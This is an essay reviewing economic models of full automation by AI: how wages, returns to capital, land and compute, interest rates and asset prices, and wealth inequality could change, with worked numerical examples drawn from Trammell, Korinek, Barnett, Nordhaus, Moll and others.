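where the exponents add up to one and L includes machine workers. If machine workers and capital both multiply by n while land stays the same, the wage is multiplied by n^(−t). Suppose both grow a hundredfold. If land's share, t, is 5 per cent, the wage falls by 21 per cent. If it is 23 per cent, the size of the gap in Hanson's exponents, the wage falls by 65 per cent.

Better technology can offset the downward pressure that scarce land puts on wages. The wage holds steady if the level of technology, A, grows at the land share, t, times the growth rate of machines and capital. If the land share is 5 per cent and machines and capital grow by 20 per cent a year, technology growth of 1 per cent a year is enough. Trammell thinks the pressure from scarce land is weak at present because natural resources receive only a small part of income.

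Land's share of income may not stay small. It is constant in the Cobb-Douglas function, but if land is hard to replace, it rises as everything else becomes abundant. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between land and all other inputs is 0.5 and land starts with 5 per cent of income. When everything else grows tenfold, land's share rises to 34 per cent and the wage falls by 52 per cent, compared with a fall of only 11 per cent under Cobb-Douglas. We can therefore infer little about an economy many times larger from today's small payments for land and energy. Trammell partly concedes this by limiting his judgement to conditions not too far from the present.

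Scarce land can also reduce what a wage will buy. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models a machine-made good and a good in fixed supply, and finds that automation raises the rent on the fixed good exactly when it lowers real spending on the automated one. For example, a family is spending £600 a month on machine-made goods when their price halves. If the family buys 50 per cent more of them, it spends £450 and has £150 left to bid for a better-located home. If every family does this, rents rise. If the family instead buys three times as much, it spends £900 and has less to offer for housing.

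### Trammell's table

Trammell summarises in a table how wages respond to full automation, assuming that capital becomes very abundant and that technology which specifically helps human workers does not change.

| | Gross but not perfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns to scale | Rise or fall | Fall |
| Constant returns to scale | Rise | Rise or fall |
| Increasing returns to scale | Rise | Rise |

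Returns to scale here count only capital and labour, so a fixed input such as land causes decreasing returns. Increasing returns might come from more specialisation in a larger economy. Trammell thinks this effect is weak too, since countries gain little output when they open to trade with similar countries.

Under constant returns, even slight complementarity between capital (K) and labour (L) makes a large difference to wages. If output equals (√K + √L)² and there are as many units of capital as of labour, the wage is 2 and labour's share is 50 per cent. With a hundred times as much capital, the wage is 11 and labour's share is 9 per cent. This economy is fully automated in the sense that capital can produce without anyone working, yet wages rise more than fivefold. But if capital and labour are perfect substitutes and output is the square root of their sum, a hundredfold increase in that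 sum cuts the wage to a tenth.

If capital and labor are perfect substitutes and returns to scale are constant, theory alone doesn't determine the wage. In the CES formula with A = 3, for example, the wage is 2 if capital's weight is one third and 1 if it is two thirds. Korinek and Suh got a low wage by letting the elasticity of substitution rise without limit while holding that weight fixed. Trammell objects that one could just as well hold something else fixed, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice.

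Trammell uses the table to answer the common worry that no one would hire a person at a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour. If only one industry gets cheap robots, its product becomes cheap and its workers do lose. But if the whole economy has constant returns, a kilowatt-hour that does valuable work is itself valuable, so the owners of power plants earn a lot and workers need not lose anything. This reply is correct, but the worry is still justified if robot labour becomes cheap relative to the equipment it needs, as in the robot-price example, or if land is scarce.

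### Capital that leaves workers behind

Economists tend to make a different mistake, according to Trammell. They assume that if machines are at all complementary to people and returns are constant, more productive capital must raise wages. The table does give that result, but only because it treats all capital as alike. Trammell's counterexample has two ways of producing things, one with capital alone and one with capital and workers:

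Y = A × (capital working alone) + (capital working with people)^α × (B × L)^(1 − α)

A measures how productive capital is on its own, and B measures how productive people are with their tools. Owners move capital between the two uses until it earns the same return in both.

In the economy of 100 workers and 100 machines, each machine earns 1. Suppose someone invents an automatic plant in which a machine produces 4 units a year without workers. Owners move machines into automatic plants until the machines still used by workers also earn 4, which happens when only 12.5 are left for the 100 workers. Output rises from 300 to 500, and the wage falls from 2 to 1.

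More saving doesn't raise the wage, because all further machines go to the automatic plants, where returns never diminish. Even if the number of machines grew a thousandfold, the wage would still be 1. Acemoglu's proof still holds, because the invention lowered the wage, not the added capital. Krugman's argument about data centres describes a milder form of the same process, in which only a small part of total capital is diverted.

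By Trammell's equations, the wage in this model is proportional to B × A^(−α/(1 − α)). If α is one third and B stays fixed, the wage halves each time A, the productivity of capital working alone, quadruples. The wage rises only if B grows more than half as fast as A, so it depends heavily on whether inventors also improve the tools that people use. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes similar opposing effects close to full automation, where the set of tasks that need people shrinks while the people who do them become more productive.

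Abundant capital can also lead firms to automate more. In Acemoglu's growth model, a higher saving rate therefore lowers the wage at first and can slow its growth afterwards. Wages in the model still rise in the long run because technology that helps workers keeps improving.

The essay *Wages under superintelligence* considers the extreme case, in which a superintelligence gets more output than people do from every unit of capital, in all tasks. It can then outbid people for all capital, leaving them with only what they can earn with their bare hands, even if AI is accumulating capital rapidly.

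This conclusion requires two strong conditions. First, capital working alone has to earn more than capital used by workers in any form, including cheap hand tools, which add a lot to a worker's output when there are few of them. Trammell's formula doesn't meet this condition, because the first tools a person gets are so productive that workers always keep some. Second, the return on capital working alone has to stay high as capital accumulates. If automatic plants eventually ran out of customers or good sites, their returns would fall, and capital would go back to equipping workers.

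### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In January 2025, Barnett estimated that the chance of human wages crashing below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive, was about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. He argues that a shortage of equipment could lower wages in the short run and, in the Epoch AI essay, that scarce land and energy could lower them in the long run.

Barnett accepts that better technology may raise wages for many years after AGI arrives, but not for ever. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation runs out, each additional machine worker lowers the wage, because the same land and energy are shared among more workers.

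Without machine workers, wages below subsistence would shrink the population until labour became scarce again. But if machines can do all the work, their numbers keep growing until the wage barely covers the energy they use. That may be much less than a person needs, as with Hanson's emulations. Land that could grow food could also hold computers, so food might become too expensive for someone who lives on wages.

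The long-run argument is convincing if production has an essential input that can't expand and technology reaches a limit. It supports the date of 2125 much less strongly, because a century of 1 per cent growth multiplies productivity by only 2.7, which is far from any physical limit.

Suppose subsistence is a fiftieth of the present wage in a rich country. For the forecast to come true within a century, wages must fall by about 4 per cent a year. If machine workers and capital grow by 30 per cent a year and technology improves by 1 per cent, the land formula gives such a fall only if fixed inputs receive about 16 per cent of income. Their share could rise to that level if land and energy prove hard to replace, but this isn't the obvious outcome.

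Wages could also reach that level without any shortage of land. In the formula for perfect substitutes, with α at one third, a fiftyfold fall in the wage requires robots to become 125,000 times cheaper relative to equipment. If their relative price halved every two years, which is Hanson's pace, this would take 34 years. In the two-sector model, capital working alone would have to become 2,500 times more productive while people's tools did not improve. Both scenarios are extreme, mainly because they assume that progress on one kind of machine does not improve the others.

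Barnett commented under Trammell's post that they had given almost exactly the same conditions for falling wages. Barnett finds the conditions for wages below subsistence fairly plausible, while Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for now and gives no forecast.

Barnett counts AGI as labour, but calling it capital would not change the mathematics. A robot that does a worker's job adds to the supply of that work under either name. This answers some critics who question Barnett's choice and argue that if we call AGI capital, the usual result applies and more of it raises wages.

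Sales could hold up even if wages were worthless and no customer had a job. Everything the economy produces would still belong to somebody, and the owners could spend what they earn on consumer goods or on more machines. Another common objection, that such an economy would have no customers, confuses wages with income.

Barnett gives two better reasons for doubt. Governments may protect human jobs by law, and customers may prefer to deal with people. He also expects people to be slow to trust AGI with management and government, which would preserve some well-paid work for a while. This is partly why his odds for 2045 are not higher.

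### A low wage and a low income

In the same essay, Barnett expects most people to live comfortably on investments, government payments and charity rather than starve. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and argue that full automation will probably make most people vastly better off while their wages collapse.

In the economy with the automatic plants, the invention raises the income of a worker who owns a machine and lowers the income of one who owns nothing. Before the invention, a worker with one machine received a wage of 2 and a rental of 1, or 3 in total. Afterwards the wage is 1 and the rental is 4, so the same worker receives 5. The income of a worker who owned nothing falls from 2 to 1.

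Trammell also expects most people's income to come eventually from interest or redistribution, even if wages hold up. Such income is less secure than a wage, because even an employer who cares nothing for workers will pay them if their work is valuable. Once it isn't, people without property depend on what voters, governments or donors decide to give, and owners depend on others continuing to respect their property. Barnett acknowledges that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case the fall in wages would leave them with nothing to live on.

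## What owners of machines, land and compute earn

When machines replace workers, the owners of machines can receive nearly all of an economy's income and still earn an ordinary return on each pound they invest. Suppose workers earn £100 million a year in total, and machines worth £625 million earn 8 per cent of their value, or £50 million. Owners then receive a third of all income. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers and nothing else is scarce, the number of machines can grow a hundredfold and they will still earn 8 per cent, while workers still earn £100 million. Owners now receive £5 billion of the £5.1 billion total, or 98 per cent, but a person with £1,000 in machines still gets £80 a year.

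### Machines that build machines

The return on a machine depends on its earnings relative to its price. If machines can build machines, earnings and price rise and fall together. Suppose a new machine takes five machine-years of work to build, and nothing else. Competition then sets its price at five years' rent, so each machine earns 20 per cent of its price a year, however many there are. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek review, the interest rate equals the number of new machines one machine can build in a year.

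Owners lose part of these earnings to wear and falling prices, as in Solow's comparison of lending money with buying a machine. The table shows a machine that costs £1,000, rents for £200 a year and loses 10 per cent of its value to wear each year.

| | New machines get 2% cheaper a year | New machines get 30% cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the used machine after a year | £882 | £630 |
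| Return | +8.2% | −17% |
| Rental needed for a return of 8.2% | £200 | £452 |

If other investments paid 8.2 per cent, nobody would buy the second machine for £1,000. Investors would wait until a shortage of machines raised the rental to £452 or the price dropped to about £440. A fast fall in machine prices therefore raises what a machine has to earn each year, but doesn't make its owner richer.

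Computers have lost value even faster. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. If its value fell that fast, the machine in the example would have to earn £659 in its first year, about two thirds of its price.

The five largest American technology firms invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. If all of the 2025 spending had gone on equipment that loses value as fast as the second machine, it would have to earn about $180 billion in its first year, after running costs, to match a return of 8.2 per cent elsewhere. The true figure is lower because some of the money went on buildings and power lines, which last much longer than chips. The spending is evidence of what firms expect to earn, which may be very different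 from what they will earn. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) cites a model by Wachter and Wachter that infers high expected growth from this investment and from industry forecasts, but with large uncertainty.

Machines can also get cheaper without new technology if making consumer goods still requires people but making machines doesn't. Trammell and Korinek describe such a case, with a Cobb-Douglas production function for consumer goods. Suppose capital's exponent is one third and machines can add 10 per cent a year to their own number, after wear. Suppose also that owners consume enough of the proceeds that the stock of machines grows by only 6 per cent a year. Output of consumer goods then grows by 2 per cent a year, and machines get 4 per cent cheaper relative to consumer goods each year. Owners earn 10 per cent measured in machines, but only 6 per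 cent measured in consumer goods. Labour keeps two thirds of the income from consumer goods, however many machines there are. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on σ being exactly one.

### When machines can reproduce themselves

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, work out when robots and equipment can multiply without people. In their model, every industry, including the one that makes robots, combines equipment with work that either people or robots can do. Robots can reproduce themselves if an hour of robot work, with unlimited equipment, produces more than one further hour of robot work.

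In one example, the elasticity of substitution between equipment and work in robot-making is 0.5. With unlimited equipment, an hour of human work in robot-making would produce two hours of robot time. If a robot does 40 per cent as much as a person, an hour of its work produces at most 0.8 hours of robot time. Making robots therefore requires human workers, so robots become more expensive whenever wages rise, and in this example nobody ever builds them. The economy stops growing and labour keeps half of all income.

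The table shows the effects of better robots. The last column, derived from the example's production functions, gives the long-run return on equipment once robots do all the work.

| Work a robot does, compared with a person | Robot time from one hour of robot work, at most | Yearly return on equipment, before wear |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 hours | 4.8% |
| 80% | 1.6 hours | 13.2% |
| 100% | 2 hours | 20.7% |

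Growth also requires somebody to keep investing. If equipment loses 5 per cent a year to wear, the return on the robots in the first row is slightly negative, so nobody saves to build more of them. The return on the robots in the second row is 8.2 per cent, so the economy grows forever if some households are willing to put off consumption for a lower return than that.

When both conditions hold, income grows without limit even if technology does not improve. Labour's share of income falls to zero unless people spend ever more of their income on goods that are hard to automate. This can happen even if σ is below one in every industry, because robots replace people in the work that equipment needs.

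Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes a rough measure of how close industries are to this point: the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital, added up along the whole supply chain. If machines made the product, and everything used to make it, without people, capital would receive the whole dollar. In electronics, capital's share is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

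### What savers do to the interest rate

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so they need a higher return to do it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula for this:

interest rate = ρ + θ × growth of consumption

Here ρ is the return people would want even if they expected to get no richer, and θ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consuming less now and more later. If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, growth of 1 per cent a year implies an interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent a year implies a rate of 31 per cent.

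When workers are scarce, savers' preferences determine the long-run interest rate. When machines can reproduce themselves, technology determines the interest rate, and savers' preferences determine how fast the economy grows. For example, the best robots in the table earn 15.7 per cent a year after wear. If ρ is 1 per cent, consumption then grows by 14.7 per cent a year when θ is 1, but by only about 7 per cent when θ is 2.

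If machines also keep getting better at building machines, growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek show that saving can't fall quickly enough to prevent this unless θ rises without limit as people get richer.

When the supply of land is fixed, the interest rate again depends on savers' preferences. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a land share of 5 per cent, full automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 per cent. Output eventually grows at the rate of technological progress divided by the land share, so progress of 1 per cent a year gives growth of 20 per cent. With the same ρ and θ = 1, the interest rate is 21 per cent. If technology then stopped improving, growth would gradually stop and the interest rate would fall to 1 per cent, but capital's share would stay at 95 per cent.

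### Copyable machines and scarce assets

Competition brings the return on a machine down to the going rate only if investors can build more machines like it. The owner of something others can't copy can charge more than it costs to supply, a difference economists call a scarcity rent. In the land example, as in Hanson's model, landowners' rent grows as fast as output even if they reinvest nothing.

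Natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income today, and their share isn't rising appreciably, according to work by Eden and Kuruc that Trammell and Korinek cite. Trammell and Korinek don't expect natural resources to become a hard limit in the foreseeable future. People use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface, and the rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the crust.

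Fast growth could use up that margin quickly. At 20 per cent a year, energy use would multiply by 5,000 in 47 years if it kept pace with output. Resources would then limit growth, and their share of income would rise, unless technology found ways to use less of them. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s, but there is no reason to expect a similar fall in steelmaking or transport.

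Owning a house is a poor way to share in these rents, because most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and neither helps to make robots or computers. Trammell and Patel note that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Sites for solar panels and robot factories may become much more valuable even if an ordinary house in Kansas City does not.

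The supply of compute can grow quickly, unlike the supply of land. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the capacity of Nvidia's chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years. Owners of existing chips can charge high rents while demand grows even faster, but only until the next batch arrives. Companies that can make the chips are in a stronger position, because a rival needs years to build a factory and learn to run it. The same is true of owners of data-centre sites that already have a large power connection.

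A developer's income from an AI model depends on the model's lead over its rivals. Suppose a model does an hour of legal work using £1 of compute, and customers would pay up to £50 for it. If the best rival needs £1.50 of compute, competition limits the price to £1.50, and the developer keeps 50p. If anyone can copy the model, the price falls to £1 and the developer keeps nothing. The work is still worth £50 to customers, so they gain £49.

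Faster progress can also shorten the time a developer has to collect its rent. If a model costs £1 billion to develop and earns £800 million a year until a better one replaces it, the developer makes £600 million if the replacement arrives after two years and loses £200 million if it arrives after one. In some of the growth models Trammell and Korinek review, this limits how fast technology can advance even if machines do all the research, because nobody would pay for inventions that become obsolete almost immediately. A developer that stayed ahead by using its own models for research could escape this limit and keep its rents for much longer.

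### Why faster growth can lower asset prices

The price of a share depends on future dividends and on the interest rate investors use to value them. If dividends grow at a constant rate,

price = next year's dividend / (interest rate − growth rate)

Faster growth raises future dividends but also the interest rate. The table shows a share that will pay £10 next year, before and after investors raise their forecast of growth from 2 to 6 per cent a year. It assumes that dividends grow as fast as consumption and that ρ is 4 per cent.

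| θ | Interest rate before | Interest rate after | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 16% | £167 | £100 |
| 1 | 6% | 10% | £250 | £250 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 7% | £333 | £1,000 |

Good news about growth lowers the price if θ is above 1, that is, if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/θ, is below 1. (Chow and colleagues state this condition backwards, but prices fall in their example, which uses an elasticity of 0.1.) Macroeconomists often assume that the elasticity is below 1, while specialists in asset prices usually assume that it is above 1.

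Shares do better than in the table if automation raises capital's share of income, because dividends then grow faster than consumption. Trammell and Patel point out that even if share prices fall, owners who keep their shares and live on the dividends still gain. People who have to sell soon after the news lose in that case. Land prices could also rise or fall, because future rents would be higher but higher interest rates would reduce their present value.

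Chow and colleagues add other reasons not to use share prices to forecast AI. The profits might go to unlisted companies, or governments might take them. Investors who feared that AI would cause human extinction would also pay less for shares. They consider interest rates a clearer signal, because both rapid growth and a risk of extinction give people less reason to save. They compared yields on inflation-linked bonds and other government bonds with professional forecasts. On average, when expected growth rose by 1 percentage point, the real interest rate rose by about half a point. But expected growth explained only a small part of the movement in interest rates, and nobody in the data forecast growth of 30 per cent.

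### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi found that American government bond yields fell around the release of major AI models. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released one. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. If investors expected AI to speed up growth, good news about AI should raise long-term interest rates, not lower them.

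In the simplest model, this means that each release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or made investors think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, was less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors do expect faster growth. AI might move income to wealthy people who save a lot, or make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. It might also enrich shareholders while people who mainly buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more.

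Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which differences between investors matter a great deal. Growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, but the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6 to over 20 per cent. The owners of machines then earn a great deal even though safe bonds pay almost nothing, so a low bond yield would not be evidence that machines will earn little.

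Andrews and Farboodi also cite a study by Björkegren, who found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This fits the idea that owners gain most from models they can keep to themselves, though other explanations are possible. The bond evidence makes it likely that investors take AI seriously, but it doesn't establish whether they expect fast growth or who they think will gain from it.

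### Nordhaus's tests for accelerating growth

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for signs of acceleration in the economy. In his model, information technology keeps improving and is a gross substitute for everything else in production. He simulated a constant workforce, capital whose productivity rises 10 per cent a year, and a σ of 1.25. In this simulation, growth stays modest for about 70 years and then accelerates sharply. Wages also grow ever faster, while labour's share of income falls towards zero.

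Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data, mostly up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, whose team includes Trammell, has kept three of the tests and added other indicators. The table compares Nordhaus's results with the Lab's July 2026 update.

| Sign of acceleration | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above one | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to track |
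| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| The ratio of capital to output is rising ever faster | No | Dropped, because it might fall instead |
| Information technology is a growing part of capital | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | Not yet included |

The Lab sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Of its twelve indicators, two give strong evidence, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. Real interest rates give mild evidence because they are high but still within their historical range. In Nordhaus's equations, output per unit of capital keeps rising, which contradicts his statement at one point that interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated.

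The two strong results are less impressive than they sound. The Lab compares recent figures with what past fluctuations around the 2010 level would produce, so an indicator can count as strong evidence just by continuing an older upward trend. The Lab describes both capital's share and the share of software and research in business assets as continuing such trends. The neutral results for output and productivity matter more, because the tests are meant to detect growth.

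Nordhaus also estimated how long the acceleration might take. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 per cent. Capital's share in America had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and he projected that at this pace it would reach 80 per cent around 2100. With labour's share of business output now at 52.8 per cent, the same pace would take another 70 years. At the pace of the year to mid-2026, it would take 18 years, but much of that year's change came from a surge in prices. Either projection could be badly wrong, since a straight line fitted to the early decades of Nordhaus's own simulation, when little changes, would miss the acceleration that follows.

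## From capital's share to inequality between people

If capital's share of income did reach 80 per cent, inequality between people would depend on who owned the capital. Suppose 100 people earn the same wage and differ only in how much capital they own. The Gini coefficient of their incomes then equals capital's share times the Gini coefficient of ownership. The table assumes that everyone who owns capital owns the same amount.

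| Who owns the machines | Capital share 33% | Capital share 80% | Capital share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 people | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 people | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 1 person | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

A larger capital share magnifies inequality of ownership, but has no effect if everyone owns the same amount.

In practice wages differ too. If the best-paid people are also the largest owners, the Gini coefficient of income is an average of the coefficients for wages and for ownership, weighted by labor's and capital's shares of income. This is roughly the case in rich countries, where people with very high pay typically also earn a lot from capital, as Moll, Rachel and Restrepo point out in *Uneven Growth* (2022). If most owners were instead retired people without wages, a rise in capital's share could at first make incomes more equal.

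### Who owns capital now

Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. A newer UBS estimate, reported by Fortune (2026), is 0.77 for wealth. Average wealth per adult is $696,277, while the median is $68,998. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of families implies higher coefficients, 0.61 for income and 0.83 for wealth. The levels depend on the source, but wealth is far more concentrated than income.

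The latest survey suggests that at most one American family in eight has no wealth or owes more than it owns, whereas Trammell and Patel put the share of Americans at about a quarter. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), the median family in the poorest quarter had a net worth of $1,700 in 2025, down from $3,800 in 2022, so at least half of the families in that quarter had some wealth. But the poorest quarter as a group owes more than it owns.

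The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 32.5 per cent of household wealth and the poorer half hold 2.3 per cent, Beren (2026) reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. Company shares and mutual funds are more concentrated. In the second quarter of 2026, the top 1 per cent held 50.9 per cent of these and the poorer half held 0.6 per cent, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026).

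Trammell and Patel use 2023 figures for four wealth groups to calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.9 for share ownership, assuming that everyone within a group owns the same amount. The true figure must be higher, because people within each group own very different amounts. In 2022, 42 per cent of families owned no shares, even through a retirement account. This had risen to 44 per cent by 2025, according to Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026).

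If everyone held the same mix of assets, a capital share of 100 per cent would raise the income coefficient to the wealth coefficient, about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and an ordinary house gains little from automation. They expect dividends to grow much faster, and the profits of new AI companies, whose ownership is even more concentrated, to grow faster still.

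Capital's share is a poor guide to inequality over a few years. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that median family income rose 7 per cent between the 2022 and 2025 surveys while average income fell 6 per cent, so income inequality decreased slightly. The likely explanation, according to Bureaucracy Times, is that the earlier survey recorded incomes for 2021, when Americans realised more capital gains than in any year since at least 1979, so top incomes fell from an unusually high level.

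### Automation and the return on wealth

So far, the example has assumed that ownership is fixed. Moll and colleagues show how automation can also concentrate ownership by raising the return on wealth.

In their model, people save as long as the return r exceeds ρ, the rate at which they discount the future. As in the formula for interest rates, θ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. A household's total wealth, including the value of its future wages, then grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/θ. But every year a fraction p of households lose all their savings and start again with only their wages. A business may fail, for example, or an heir may spend the family fortune. Write K for the total capital stock and W for total yearly wages. Capital stays constant when new saving equals these losses:

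[(r − ρ)/θ] × (K + W/r) = p × K

Rearranging gives

r − ρ = p × θ × (capital's share of income after depreciation)

If p is 4 per cent, θ is 2 and capital's net share is 25 per cent, the return exceeds the discount rate by 2 percentage points, and the wealth of households that avoid losses grows by 1 per cent a year. If automation raises capital's net share to 50 per cent, the gap doubles to 4 points and their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year.

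The return to capital has to rise because everyone who owns capital once had only their wages to save from. When production needs more capital relative to labour, households must build up their savings faster, and they do so only if the return is higher.

The same process determines how unequal the top of the distribution is. Moll and colleagues measure this inequality with an index equal to the growth rate of surviving fortunes divided by p. In the model, the index equals capital's net share. Rarer losses let fortunes last longer but also lower the return, and the two effects cancel. As capital's net share approaches 100 per cent, the index approaches 1, the value at which a tiny fraction of people own almost everything.

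This differs from the effect in the first table, where a larger capital share raises inequality by giving more weight to income that is distributed more unequally than wages. Moll and colleagues consider that effect too small to explain the data. For example, if the Gini coefficient is 0.4 for wages and 0.75 for capital income, a rise in capital's share from 34.5 to 43 per cent adds only 0.03 to the Gini coefficient for total income.

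A higher return also leaves less for workers. In Caselli and Manning's theorem, the interest rate stays the same, so workers receive the whole gain from new technology. Here, some of the gain goes to owners:

growth of productivity = labour share × growth of wages + capital share × growth of the rental rate

Suppose automation raises productivity by 2.5 per cent and the rental rate of capital by 10 per cent. With a capital share of 34.5 per cent, the higher rental rate increases payments to capital by about 3.5 per cent of output. This exceeds the productivity gain, so the average wage falls by a little over 1 per cent.

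Moll and colleagues estimate how much of this may have happened by feeding into their model the rise in America's capital share from 34.5 per cent in 1980 to 43 per cent in 2014. They assume that machines do the automated tasks 30 per cent more cheaply than people did. In the model, the return on wealth rises permanently from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent, and output rises by 11 per cent. The average wage is 3 per cent lower in 2020 and 1 per cent lower in the long run.

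This simple version produces far too little inequality at the top, with an index of about 0.2 compared with 0.7 in the data. In an extended version with risky investments, automation raises the index from 0.54 to 0.65, which means the income needed to be in the top 0.1 per cent rises from 3.5 to 4.5 times the income needed to be in the top 1 per cent. The increase is about three quarters of the one that Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated for the United States.

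Three quarters is probably too high an estimate of automation's contribution, because the calibration attributes the whole decline in labour's share to automation. Market power and weaker bargaining may explain much of that decline. The assumption that returns have risen is easier to defend, even though government bond yields have fallen. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' whole portfolios has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, partly because low bond yields let investors borrow cheaply to buy assets that earn more.

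### Saving when only capital earns

In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued that full automation would make inequality grow without limit unless governments acted. They reasoned that once machines could produce without workers, saving by the rich would no longer lower the return on capital or raise wages.

If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses, inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates. Suppose two families each own £1 million that earns 10 per cent a year. One spends half its return and the other spends a tenth. After 50 years, the first has £11.5 million and the second has £74 million. After 100 years, the second is 42 times as rich as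 the first.

Rich people also tend to earn higher returns. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, probably because they could afford better managers and had access to more kinds of investment. Much of an economy's growth comes from small, new firms that expand quickly while they are still private. At that stage, only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

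Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue because more and more of a firm's value is technology that outsiders find hard to judge. They also think that if a few people owned nearly everything, fewer firms would sell shares to the public. AI could reverse the trend by making private firms easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply. Even a small difference in returns matters over time, since over a century £1 at 11 per cent grows to about 2.5 times as much as £1 at 10 per cent.

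New fortunes now displace some old ones because founders without much capital can become rich. When machines do the work of entrepreneurs, their owners keep those gains. Families could still lose their fortunes by spending them, but could never earn them back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more of the rich to use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly. Charitable foundations could also outgrow most families. American foundations must spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, but this hardly slows their growth if returns are much higher.

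How much risk people take also affects inequality. Suppose an investment is equally likely to triple a stake or lose it all. Someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth every year typically gets about 6 per cent richer a year. Someone who stakes half typically gets no richer, and someone who stakes everything is soon ruined. The Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth, recommends staking a quarter. If everyone has the same saving rate and opportunities, the people who roughly follow this rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

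### Young workers and poor countries

Saving from wages spreads capital between generations. Young people save part of their wages to live on when they are old, and the capital they build up raises the next generation's wages. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff's *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012) examined what happens if smart machines lower the wages that young people save from.

An example shows how a useful invention can make an economy poorer. People work when young, invest half of their pay in machines, and live on the income from those machines in old age. Machines last one generation. Production is Cobb-Douglas with a capital share of one half, until somebody invents the automatic plant from Trammell's example, where each machine produces 4 units without workers.

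| | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Income of a young worker | Income of a retired person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| When the plant arrives | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Every later generation | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| If the retired always pay 1 to the young | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The invention at first raises output by a quarter and doubles the income of people who are already retired. But the young earn half as much, so they save half as much, and output per worker then drops below its original level. Every later generation has less to spend when young and no more when old. If each retired generation instead pays 1 unit per person to the young, saving holds up and every generation gains.

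The result depends on retired people leaving nothing to their children, but many do leave them something. Trammell and Patel expect parents in an automated economy to hand over wealth earlier, because otherwise people would be poor for most of their lives and extremely rich at the end. In the United States, families headed by someone aged 75 or older are already the wealthiest, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026), while the median wealth of families headed by someone under 35 fell by 23 per cent between 2022 and 2025, to $33,000. That fall isn't evidence for Sachs and Kotlikoff's mechanism, because the Federal Reserve attributes it to the reversal of earlier gains in the value of businesses.

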